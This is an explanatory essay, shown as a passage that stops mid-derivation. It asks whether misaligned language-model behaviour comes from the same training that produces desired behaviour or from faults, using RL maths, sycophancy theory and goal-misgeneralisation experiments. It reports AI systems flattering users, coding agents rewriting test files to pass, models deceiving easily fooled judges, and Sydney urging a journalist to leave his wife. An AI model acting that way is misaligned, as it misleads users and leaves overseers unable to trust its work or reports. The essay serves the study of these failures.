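# Whether misaligned AI behaviour comes from the same training process as desired behaviour

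## Two explanations of undesired behaviour and how to tell them apart

A large language model is the program that produces the text in a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Developers train it on examples and feedback rather than writing rules for its behaviour, and the trained model sometimes does things they did not want, such as flattering the user, cheating on a task that software marks automatically, or giving a false account of its own work. There are two broad explanations. Either the process that made the model useful also produced this behaviour, or the behaviour came from a malfunction.

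Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is the easiest case to examine. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that led the model to endorse users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the behaviour to a combination of changes, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the changes together probably weakened the main score, which had limited flattery. On this account nothing malfunctioned, because the software counted real clicks and training made high-scoring answers more likely, as it is designed to do.

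A fault in training could also produce the same flattery. Suppose the developers combine a score for accuracy with a score for user approval. Halfway through training, the program that computes the accuracy score crashes and from then on gives every answer the same mark. Only approval now distinguishes one answer from another, so the model gradually becomes flattering. An engineer finds the crash, restarts the program and repeats the training, and the flattery is gone. The fault explains the behaviour in this case, but the flattery also depended on users liking praise. If they had not, the crash would have made the model careless but no more flattering than before.

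The two flattering models could match in every answer they give, so nobody could tell the histories apart by reading conversations. The shared-origin explanation covers the first history. It holds that the training process, working as it should, produces undesired and desired behaviour alike. The malfunction explanation covers the crash. It holds that undesired behaviour comes from a distinct fault, such as a software bug, corrupted data or a broken component, without which it would not occur. A "fault" here has to mean a departure from what the developers set up. A score that faithfully measures the wrong thing is a bad choice of score, and if bad choices counted as faults the malfunction explanation would win every case by definition. (Philosophers have other accounts of what it is for something to fail to work, and some of them draw the line elsewhere.)

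### How training shapes a model

A model is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them. Developers choose a loss, a formula that gives a high number when the output is far from the target and a low number when it is close, and a procedure called gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. With θ for the parameters and L for the loss, each step is

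θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η sets the size of the step.

In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) illustrates the procedure with a single parameter by finding the probability of heads, p, that best accounts for 17 heads in 20 coin tosses. The chance of such a record is 1140 p¹⁷(1 − p)³, which is greatest at p = 0.85. If the loss is minus the logarithm of that chance, its slope at p = 0.5 is −17/0.5 + 3/0.5 = −28. The loss falls as p rises, so gradient descent starting there raises p and, with small enough steps, settles at 0.85, where the slope is zero. If three of the recorded heads were actually tails, the right answer would be 14/20, or 0.70, but gradient descent would still settle at 0.85. It would be working correctly in both cases, because it minimises the loss on the recorded tosses and has no way to detect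 errors in the record.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. As the model lowers this loss, it learns grammar, facts and the habits of the people who wrote the text, including flattery. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as well-written answers to questions.

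Reinforcement learning (RL) dispenses with the example to copy. The model writes several responses to a prompt, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. In its simplest form the update is

change in θ ∝ (r − r̄) ∇ log p(response | prompt)

where r is the response's score and r̄ the average score. Say a user asks about a weak business plan, and a candid answer scores 0.4 while a flattering one scores 0.9. The average is 0.65, so the update pushes the flattering answer up with a weight of 0.25 and the candid one down with the same weight. The formula has no term for the reason behind a score.

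In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people typically compare pairs of responses, and a second model trained to predict their choices provides the score. In RL with automatic checkers, which developers use for mathematics and code, a program tests whether the answer matches the key or the software runs. Human raters can reward tact and clarity, which these programs can't check, but they can also reward wrong answers that please them.

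Training determines the model's behaviour only on the cases in the training data. Developers care about how it behaves on cases it has not met, which is called generalisation. Hanada's reason for testing a model on data held back from training is that it might have memorised the old answers and be useless on new ones. More importantly here, many different parameter settings can fit the training data equally well but produce different behaviour elsewhere. For example, if raters rewarded warmth in conversations about poems and business plans, the data do not determine how the model will respond to a user who describes chest pain and hopes to hear that it is nothing.

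### Which behaviour counts as misaligned

Researchers call much of this behaviour misaligned, but they disagree on what the word covers, and some define it in ways that assume a particular cause without saying so.

Several papers define misalignment by what the system does. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* defines it as a systematic discrepancy between the intended training objective and the deployed model's behaviour. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions in which programmers worked with AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text), requires stricter evidence, recording misalignment only where the programmer visibly corrects the agent or pushes back. This makes misalignment countable, but it also includes plain incompetence, since an agent that tries to follow an instruction and botches it has failed to execute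 it correctly. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer, excludes incompetence. It counts even a clumsy or unsuccessful action as aligned if the action serves the user's instruction, does no unauthorised or undesired harm, and can reasonably be seen as a step towards the task. Under this definition, an agent that obeys an instruction an attacker has planted on a web page is misaligned, even if nothing in its training went wrong.

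Other definitions locate misalignment in goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects three from the philosophical literature. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human point of view. Leonard Dung's definition is broader and covers goals, values or whatever objective function the model optimises. Joe Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour rather than misaligned goals, but he counts only unintended behaviour that arises "specifically in virtue of problems with an AI system's objectives". Thorstad points out that a definition by goals is easy to meet, since a system that valued human tea-drinking slightly too much would be misaligned even if no one ever noticed.

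Bengio and colleagues use both kinds of definition. In their glossary, misalignment is a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. In their box on its causes, a model is misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. They also discuss misalignment under the heading "Risks from malfunctions", but they use "malfunction" for any failure to operate as the developer or user intended. GPT-4o's flattery was a malfunction in that sense whatever caused it, so the heading is not evidence for the malfunction explanation, in which the word has a narrower meaning.

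A hypothetical incident shows how much the choice of explanation can matter. A company that runs a navigation app releases four improvements at once, including a stronger tendency to steer drivers away from expected congestion. Its internal checks look good, and users in trials like most of the changes. Then seven collisions happen within half an hour on an icy road below a ski resort. The app is allowed to divert up to 400 vehicles an hour onto a nearby county road, which is that road's listed capacity. But the code applies the limit to each collision separately, so seven collisions allow 2,800 vehicles an hour. Over two hours, 5,000 vehicles take the county road, about six times its capacity. The road has no mobile reception, so the app never detects the jam, and hundreds of people spend the night in the snow.

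Nobody intended the result, so the app was misaligned if misalignment means only that behaviour conflicts with intentions. On Carlsmith's definition it was not misaligned, or at least not obviously so. Its objective of sending drivers round a blockage was good, and the fault was in how it applied the traffic limit. If a programmer had applied the limit to the road as a whole, diverted traffic would have stayed at 400 an hour with everything else unchanged. The malfunction explanation fits this case very well. As in OpenAI's case, several changes that each looked good produced a bad result when combined. But the cause was of a different kind, because a person wrote the app's faulty rule and feedback played no part in shaping it.

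A workable definition of misaligned behaviour is behaviour that goes against what the developers intended because of what the system has learned to do, and not because it lacks ability. If every bad outcome counted, ordinary bugs would be grouped with learned flattery, and the question of origin would have no single answer. The definition leaves open whether the system has hidden goals. *Four LLM Loss Functions Four Flavors of LLM Misalignment*, an essay, does the same by restricting the word to behaviour and setting aside whether any deep motives lie underneath. Because the definition requires that the system learned the behaviour, it excludes the traffic jam and every bug that strikes only after training, and so loses some of the malfunction explanation's best cases. That explanation is left with faults that act through learning: the crashed accuracy score, a batch of examples with the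 labels swapped, and the misread tally of coin tosses.

### Four things that good and bad behaviour might share

It is undeniable but uninformative that gradient descent set all of a model's parameters, so the shared-origin explanation has to claim more than that. Gradient descent produced the flattery, the correct French and the working code, and it would equally have produced any behaviour that resulted from the crashed score. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". The remark is fair, but it can't help us choose between the two explanations because it applies to everything a model does.

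"The same process" could refer to the update rule, the training signal, the way the model generalises, or the mechanisms active when it answers. Bad behaviour can share some of these with good behaviour but not others.

The update rule is the formula that turns a loss or a score into new parameters. The same rule almost always produces both good and bad behaviour. The exceptions are bugs in the training code, such as a sign error that makes each step raise the loss.

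The claim that wanted and unwanted behaviour come from the same process is informative when it refers to the training signal, the set of examples and scores that the update rule works from. It then means that the scores which favoured the wanted behaviour also favoured the unwanted one. For flattery, there is some direct support. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarises a study by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in all five of the assistants they examined and a measurable tendency in human preference data to favour answers that match the user's views over accurate ones. The paper conjectures that raters mark an answer down either because it is wrong or because it is uncomfortable to read, and that a single score merges the two complaints. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) are more guarded about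 the earlier evidence, which they describe as mostly observational. Flattery can get stronger after RLHF, but it is often unclear whether the learned score, the optimisation algorithm or some interaction of the two is responsible.

GPT-4o is an awkward test of this claim because its flattery shared a training signal with some of the model's good behaviour but not all of it. OpenAI describes the click score as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The same clicks therefore reflected both real complaints and a preference for agreement. But the click score was added to a main score that had discouraged flattery.

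Desired and undesired behaviour can both come from generalisation, the tendency of a model to apply what it learned in training to other cases, even when the training signals differ. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers used RL to reward OpenAI's model o3-mini for incorrect answers, and significant misalignment followed in many of the domains they tried. The signal was deliberately wrong, and nobody would use it to make a model helpful. But the spread from wrong answers to broader misconduct may follow the same tendency that makes a model courteous on new topics after training on a modest set of courteous examples.

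The machinery at run time is the activity inside the network while it produces an answer. Shared machinery would mean that the internal patterns behind flattery also help produce ordinary tact or encouragement. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* suggests that RL on wrong answers may tap "into a representation already present in the model", and *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* reports work in which researchers caused or suppressed misalignment by adjusting such internal features directly. Neither the suggestion nor this work shows that the features also contribute to desired behaviour. A behaviour could be trained with the usual rule and the usual scores and still depend on parts of the network that do nothing else.

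The imagined crash divides in the same way. The signal was broken, but the update rule was sound, the flattery spread to new topics as normal, and the machinery behind it may well have been that of ordinary friendliness. Both explanations are therefore partly right, since a malfunction in the signal produced the flattery through otherwise ordinary training.

### Five tests

The two explanations give different predictions on five tests. They do so cleanly only in the pure cases, which the table sets out.

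| Test | If the origin is shared | If there is a fault | Where the test bears most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair: does the behaviour vanish when someone repairs a fault and leaves training otherwise unchanged? | No. Any repair leaves it in place | Yes | Training signal |
| Growth: does it increase with training? | Yes, as long as the signal favours it | It follows the fault, and more sound training adds nothing | Training signal |
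| Company: does it appear together with desired skills? | Yes. Versions that gain the skill gain the behaviour | Only by coincidence | Training signal, generalisation |
| Removal: can developers remove it without loss of ability? | Not if the skill uses the same machinery | Yes | Machinery at run time |
| Spread: does the same method also spread good behaviour? | Yes | There is no reason to expect it | Generalisation |

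Repair is the most direct of these and the hardest to carry out. A proper version would train the model twice, with and without the suspected fault, and change nothing else. Few developers will repeat a long and expensive run just to identify a cause. They usually go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did, but a rollback undoes every change at once. The GPT-4o update had combined the click score with changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI claims only that each "may have played a part". The flattery subsided when the old version returned, as expected under either explanation. It is also unclear what counts as a repair, because deleting the click score means choosing a different signal. If a behaviour disappears when the signal changes, that is good evidence that the signal produced it, but not that the signal was faulty.

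Misbehaviour that grows with training is weaker evidence of a sound training signal than it seems, because a persistent fault in the signal would produce the same growth. *Four LLM Loss Functions Four Flavors of LLM Misalignment* proposes a rule of thumb that the more of a given kind of training a model receives, the more of the matching misbehaviour it shows. Training on human approval leads to flattery, and training on automatic checkers leads to literal-minded cheating. The paper acknowledges that it relies on other people's reports, so the rule is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding. Even if the rule holds, misalignment also rose as training went on in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, where the researchers had corrupted the signal themselves. A rising curve therefore counts against one-off faults, such as a damaged file, but does not rule out corrupted data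 or broken scores.

Flattery is again the obvious candidate for the test of company. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that desirable qualities such as trying to be useful or supportive "can have unintended side effects". If that is right, versions of a model that become more supportive should also become more flattering. The comparison has to hold the total amount of training fixed, because nearly everything about a model changes as training proceeds, and two behaviours can increase together for that reason alone.

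People most often over-interpret the test of removing the undesired behaviour. A developer who trains flattery out of a model and finds it as capable as before has shown that the flattery and the capabilities do not depend heavily on the same mechanisms. This is very little evidence about where the flattery came from, because the same update rule and scores can produce two separate habits, and further training can then remove one of them. Removal that harms other abilities is more informative, since a simple fault should come out without damage, though a crude removal method can cause damage itself. The result also depends on which abilities the developer measures afterwards. A model that has stopped flattering may do just as well at mathematics but be worse at comforting someone.

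The test of spread requires an experiment that trains a model on good examples instead of bad ones. If a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general because models ordinarily tend to generalise, a narrow set of good examples should make it behave well in general. If the bad examples instead broke something, there is no reason to expect good examples to produce a matching improvement. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, whose team has run experiments with bad examples, discusses the possibility that good behaviour generalises too. A failure to find this effect would be hard to interpret in most models, because developers have already trained them to behave well, so there is little room for improvement. The experiment therefore works best on a model that starts out neutral or bad.

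## What theory predicts: rewards, imitation and generalisation

An optimiser that works exactly as designed can still produce a model that flatters if flattery scores higher by some margin and the starting model sometimes flatters. The mathematics of RL makes both conditions precise and gives the size of the effect.

### What the update contains

Let p_θ(y | x) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives the response y to the prompt x, and let r(x, y) be the score of that response. The aim of RL is to make the average score as high as possible:

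J(θ) = Σ_y p_θ(y | x) r(x, y)

The sum runs over every response the model could write, which is far too many to list. But the slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, so ∇p = p ∇ log p, and therefore

∇J(θ) = Σ_y p_θ(y | x) r(x, y) ∇ log p_θ(y | x)

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses. Developers can estimate it by having the model write a few responses, scoring each one and averaging r ∇ log p. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) credits this step to Williams, who published it in 1992. The earlier version of the update used r − r̄ instead of r. Subtracting the average score makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value, because the probabilities sum to one, which means Σ p ∇ log p = 0.

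Only the reward, r, carries information about whether a response was good. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the coefficient of ∇ log p in the basic method as r(x, y) alone. Suppose two companies start from the same model and train on the same prompts with the same click score, but one wants a candid adviser and the other wants a companion that praises its users. If the random numbers also match, the two models will have identical parameters. Both will flatter users, which is misaligned behaviour for the first company and desired behaviour for the second.

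Developers' intentions affect training only through their choices of scores, prompts and run length. Anything they wanted but did not build into those choices has no influence on the result.

The same derivation applies to a whole sequence of actions by an agent. The probability of a sequence depends partly on how the environment responds to each action, such as what a computer does when the agent runs a command. These responses do not depend on θ, so their slopes are zero and they drop out. The agent's effects on its environment can therefore affect the update only through the score. If a coding agent gets full marks by rewriting the test file, training strengthens that action as much as it would have strengthened an honest repair with the same marks.

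### How far a reward shifts behaviour

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a model that chases the score alone can drift into strange text. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they separate. With p₀ for the starting probabilities and p for the new ones, the problem for a single prompt is to maximise

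Σ_y p(y) r(y) − β Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)]

where β sets the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short solution. The new probabilities have to sum to one, so add the term λ(Σ p(y) − 1) and set the slope with respect to each p(y) to zero:

r(y) − β (log [p(y) / p₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log p(y) = log p₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, or

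p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. This result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, traces it through control theory, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

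Suppose the model has only two possible answers for the user with the weak business plan, one flattering and one candid. The flattering answer starts at a probability of 10% and earns one more unit of reward than the candid one, and β is 0.25. The odds of flattery then rise by a factor of e⁴, about 55, from 1:9 to roughly 6:1, a probability of about 86%.

The optimum is 86% and not 100% because going further would add more penalty than reward. If the candid answer's reward is set to zero, the starting model has an average reward of 0.10 and no penalty. At 86%, the average reward is 0.86 and the penalty is about 0.40, which leaves 0.46. At 100%, the reward would be 1 and the penalty 0.58, which leaves only 0.42.

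If the answers are swapped, so that the accurate one starts at 10% and earns the extra unit of reward, it also rises to 86%. The same calculation applies to wanted and unwanted behaviour, and this is the most exact form of the shared-origin explanation. It covers the update rule and the training signal but not the mechanism that operates at run time, because the derivation treats the model as a list of probabilities and would hold for any mechanism that produced them.

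The size of the shift depends heavily on β and the answer's starting probability, which developers rarely think of as moral choices. With β at 1, the flattering answer only reaches 23%, but with β at 0.1, it exceeds 99.9%. An answer that starts at 0.1% climbs to about 5% for the same reward, and one that starts at one in a million needs an advantage of about 3.5 units to become as likely as the alternative. An answer that starts at exactly zero stays there, because in this idealised setting RL can only reweight what the starting model might already have written.

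### When raters' preferences produce flattery

The worked example assumed that flattery earns more. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia work out when it does. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief and sort the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. If a is the starting probability of agreement, and training reaches the optimum just derived, then

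change in the probability of agreement = a (1 − a) (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average among correcting ones, and Z is the average over all responses. In the example above, m₁ is 54.6, m₀ is 1 and Z is 6.36, so agreement rises by 76 percentage points, from 10% to 86%.

Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When β is large, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two groups. When β is small, rare but very high rewards can dominate and reverse the result. Suppose agreeing responses always earn 1, while corrections earn 0 except for one in a hundred that is brilliant and earns 2. At β = 1, m₁ is about 2.7 and m₀ about 1.1, so training increases agreement. At β = 0.2, m₁ is about 148 and m₀ about 221, so training reduces it. This complicates the test of growth, because an undesired behaviour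 can rise and then fall as optimisation gets stronger, even when the reward signal is sound and does not change.

RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which raters prefer one response to another with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first response's reward minus the second's. This makes d the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first response. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia consider pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. They prove that the learned reward is higher on average for the agreeing responses exactly when the log-odds that raters prefer those responses are positive on average.

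That condition differs from raters preferring agreement most of the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, while the rest are grovelling and win 1%. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the few answers that raters strongly dislike pull the average log-odds down to about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

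These theorems make strong assumptions: unlimited comparison data, a reward model flexible enough to fit the data, and training that finds the exact optimum. The equivalence also requires human preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry form. If they do not, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* offers only the weaker guarantee that the reward favours agreement when the raters' bias is large compared with the fitting error.

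The paper also measures how often real reward models meet the condition. The researchers took factual questions, planted a false belief in each prompt, and instructed a model to write 64 answers agreeing with the belief and 64 correcting it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. This method only selected among finished answers and didn't change the model's parameters, but it's the best support the theory has, because the same pressure towards higher scores increased flattery on some prompts and honesty on others.

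Shapira, Benade and Procaccia conclude that flattery reflects the raters' preferences and is not a failure in learning the reward. They suggest, more tentatively, that raters may favour answers that feel supportive or may share the user's mistake. The second possibility suggests that flattery should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, a conjecture other researchers could check.

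The remedy they derive is to subtract a penalty of β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the worked example, the penalty is exactly one unit, which cancels the advantage of flattery and returns the model to its original 10%, not to zero. Developers would also need a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and a model can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

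### Goodhart's law

Flattery is one case of a pattern that economists named after Charles Goodhart. In its familiar wording, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The optimum above shows how this happens. Write the reward as r = g + e, where g is what the developers actually value and e is the error in the score. Then

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(g(y)/β) exp(e(y)/β)

Lowering β strengthens both factors. A flattering answer might be worth two units less than a candid one and still score higher, if the error in its favour is three units.

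Whether more optimisation eventually does harm depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose a program that marks essays is usually right to within a point but gives one essay in a thousand an undeserved bonus of 50 points. A student who writes five drafts and submits the one with the highest mark will almost always submit a good one. A student who generates 10,000 drafts will be choosing among the ten or so that got the bonus, so nearly all the extra searching is wasted. If the bonus tends to go to bad essays, the extra searching makes the result worse.

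Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, summarise recent mathematics on what happens to a developer's true goal when an AI is optimised for an imperfect score. When extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors in the score, further optimisation keeps helping (the benign regime). As large errors become more common, the highest scores are no longer related to the goal (the weak regime). In the strong regime, further optimisation reduces what the developers value. Maier and colleagues consider the strong regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a score can leave out so many aspects of human preferences.

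That last step is a conjecture. The underlying theorems cover particular families of probability distributions, and Maier and colleagues themselves argue that nobody can measure how the errors are distributed when the true goal has no mathematical definition. Without that measurement, we can neither rule out the strong regime nor call it the default. But the regime makes little difference to the question of where misaligned behaviour comes from, because in every regime the optimiser works correctly and the harm comes from the gap between score and goal.

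### Four training signals and four kinds of misbehaviour

The starting probabilities, taken as given so far, come from imitation. Just as gradient descent settled at 0.85 for 17 heads in 20 tosses, a model that imitates perfectly will flatter as often as the people in its training corpus do.

Steven Byrnes builds on this in *Four LLM Loss Functions Four Flavors of LLM Misalignment* (2026), where he proposes that each of four training signals leads to a recognisable kind of misbehaviour.

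| Training signal | Expected misbehaviour | Byrnes's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of text | Human vices such as pride, jealousy and spite | Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot of 2023, which urged a journalist to leave his wife; emergent misalignment |
| Human approval | Flattery | GPT-4o |
| Automatic checkers | Satisfying the checker by any means, as a genie grants a wish literally | The break-in at the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents |
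| Approval by another model | Lying and trickery where the judge is easy to fool | Ryan Greenblatt's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* |

He doesn't expect literal-minded cheating under the last signal, because a judge that reads natural language can roughly follow what an instruction was meant to achieve. But the judge gets confused on hard tasks. A model trained with both checkers and judges should therefore learn to guess from context which is grading it, then cheat literally when it expects a checker and deceive when it expects a judge. The simple rule of "more training, more misbehaviour" does not predict this.

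One objection from readers of the essay was that imitation can't explain why Sydney behaved so much worse than other chatbots of the same period. I think this is the most damaging of their objections for the top row of the table. If the same signal produces both a spiteful chatbot and placid ones, something else must explain the difference, possibly a fault in Sydney's training.

Another reader asked why human and model judges need separate rows, since people who rate long transcripts often use the same rubrics that developers give to models. Byrnes replied that the two overlap, but that the tricks that get a high rating from a person are not quite the same as those that get one from a model. He also had second thoughts and suggested separating approval for good conduct from approval for ability, whether a person or a model gives it.

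A third reader pointed out that every language model learns by imitation first, so the human vices should be a baseline beneath the other kinds, not an alternative to them. Byrnes accepted that the kinds can mix. He argued that a model behaving at random is useless but not misaligned, so any recognisable behaviour that is unlikely to arise by chance must have a source, probably one of the training stages.

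The exchange about distillation is the most relevant to where misbehaviour comes from. In distillation, developers record the output of one model and train another to imitate it. If the first model learned to cheat while being trained with automatic checkers, Byrnes expects the second to cheat in the same way, even though its own loss is pure imitation. If he is right, the kind of misbehaviour depends on what the data contain and how they were produced, not on the loss function alone. Emergent misalignment also fits the table poorly, because it can follow from training on insecure code, which displays no jealousy or spite for the model to copy. Much of it must therefore come from generalisation.

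### When the reward is correct

Generalisation can produce undesired behaviour even when nothing is wrong with the training signal. The standard demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a small network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, which was 10. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

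After the agent had learned to play well, the researchers put the coin in random places, and the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. It still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, so its skill carried over to the new levels but its apparent goal did not. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards, and an update based only on reward can't favour one over the other.

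This failure would be hard to see from the success rate alone. In a later experiment of the same design, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because many coins lie on the way. *CoinRun* also describes a different learning method whose agent went back for coins it had missed, although it had received no reward information in the altered levels. The method did learn from seeing those levels, so the comparison isn't like for like, but it suggests that the agent's goal depended on how it learned as well as on the rewards.

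When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. In those levels, the two goals earned different rewards. The original levels were exactly what the researchers had set up and their rewards were accurate, so it would be odd to call this change a repair.

In another of their experiments, it is hard even to say which goal is the right one. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The same training had therefore produced success if the designers wanted the agent to seek yellow things, or misalignment if they wanted it to seek lines.

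In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralisation without assuming reinforcement learning. It can occur when several parameter settings fit the training data equally well and training happens to arrive at one that produces the wrong behaviour in a new situation. They use the term only if the model can pursue the intended goal in that situation but its behaviour fits a different goal. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or want anything.

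One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following and received repeated penalties, which it could observe. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The agent had the same parameters in both cases, and both failures came from applying what it had learned to inputs unlike those in training, although an onlooker would probably call the stuck agent broken and the obedient one misguided.

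An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training data contain evidence for the right one, if that evidence is too rare. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. Only apples earned a reward, so the data contained the information needed to tell the goals apart. But training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present for that long, so the agent rarely encountered situations without them. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, whereas agents trained on 100-step episodes did not.

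### Which errors are malfunctions

Statisticians divide a trained model's shortfall into three parts. In the form that Maier and colleagues use, with L for the loss on the situations the model will actually meet,

L(trained model) − L(best possible model) = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error is the loss that remains because no setting of the parameters can represent the best possible model. Estimation error comes from training on a limited sample of situations. Optimisation error comes from stopping before the best fit to that sample. For example, a program might estimate a coin's chance of heads from 20 tosses, 17 of them heads, when the true chance is 80%. If the program can store the probability only in quarters, the closest it can get is 0.75, and the remaining loss is approximation error. If it can store any number, it settles at 0.85, and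 the loss is estimation error. If someone stops it at 0.60, most of the loss is optimisation error.

Maier and colleagues treat all three parts as zero or more, but optimisation error can be negative. Stopping the program at 0.82 on its way to 0.85 leaves it closer to the truth than letting it finish would. Developers often stop training early on purpose.

None of the three errors is in itself a malfunction, because every finite model has limited capacity, every data set is a sample and every training run ends. But a real fault can add to any of them. A bug that freezes half the parameters would increase the approximation error, a batch of swapped labels the estimation error, and a sign mistake in the update the optimisation error. The formula gives only the loss each error adds, so it cannot be used to tell a fault from an ordinary limit.

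Goal misgeneralisation is a kind of estimation error, but the usual remedy, more data, would not have helped the CoinRun agent. More levels with the coin at the right-hand end would have left the goal just as ambiguous. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay for general readers, gives the example of a military drone trained on images in which every soldier wears a hat and no civilian does. The drone then shoots a child in a hat, although its aim is good and its training data contain no mistakes. A commenter objected that if such cases count as misalignment, ordinary buggy code should too. But buggy code differs from what its author meant to write, whereas the drone's training ran exactly as planned and the plan did not account for children in hats.

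The sum of the three errors mostly leaves out flattery, because all three measure distance from the best possible score. Maier and colleagues treat the gap between the score and the developers' intentions as a separate problem, misspecification. In the worked example, the model with no error at all flatters 86% of the time. A run that stopped halfway, with flattery at 50%, would have a larger optimisation error but produce a more honest model. Better optimisation therefore increases flattery in this example, which is the opposite of what we would expect if poor optimisation caused it.

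### From possibility to frequency

These results show that undesired behaviour can arise without any fault, but not how often it does. To calculate how often a deployed model flatters, someone would need the starting probability of flattery for the prompts users send, the difference in reward on each prompt, and a value of β that describes a real training run, which may never reach the optimum. The 30–40% figure cannot be used instead, because it describes public reward models on questions with a planted false belief. The conditions for goal misgeneralisation do not give a frequency either. Langosco and colleagues think that almost every real-world problem meets them, but stress that meeting them does not guarantee that a model will learn the wrong goal.

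The formulas apply equally to a broken score. The faulty reward from the imagined crash enters the exponential like any other, and the model moves to the new optimum. Researchers therefore cannot infer a fault from bad behaviour alone, or rule one out because the optimiser worked correctly. To find out whether there was a fault, they need experiments in which they control the signal, or records of the particular training run.

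## False statements as a statistical result of training

Theory does give a minimum frequency for one kind of undesired behaviour. Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with complete confidence, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

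A model that doesn't know someone's birthday lacks an ability, which isn't misaligned behaviour as defined earlier. Inventing a birthday is more than a lack of ability, because the model could have written "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces false statements even when the training text contains none, and that later training fails to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing.

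### From judging statements to writing them

The first step connects writing true statements to judging whether a statement is true. A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so anyone can use it to judge truth by accepting the statements to which it assigns a high probability and rejecting the rest. If many of these judgments are wrong, the model must also write many false statements.

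Let V be the set of true statements and E the set of plausible false ones, and suppose the training text comes only from V. Half the statements in the judging test come from the same source as the training text, and half are random picks from E. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Then

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudgement) − |V|/|E| − δ

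Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text.

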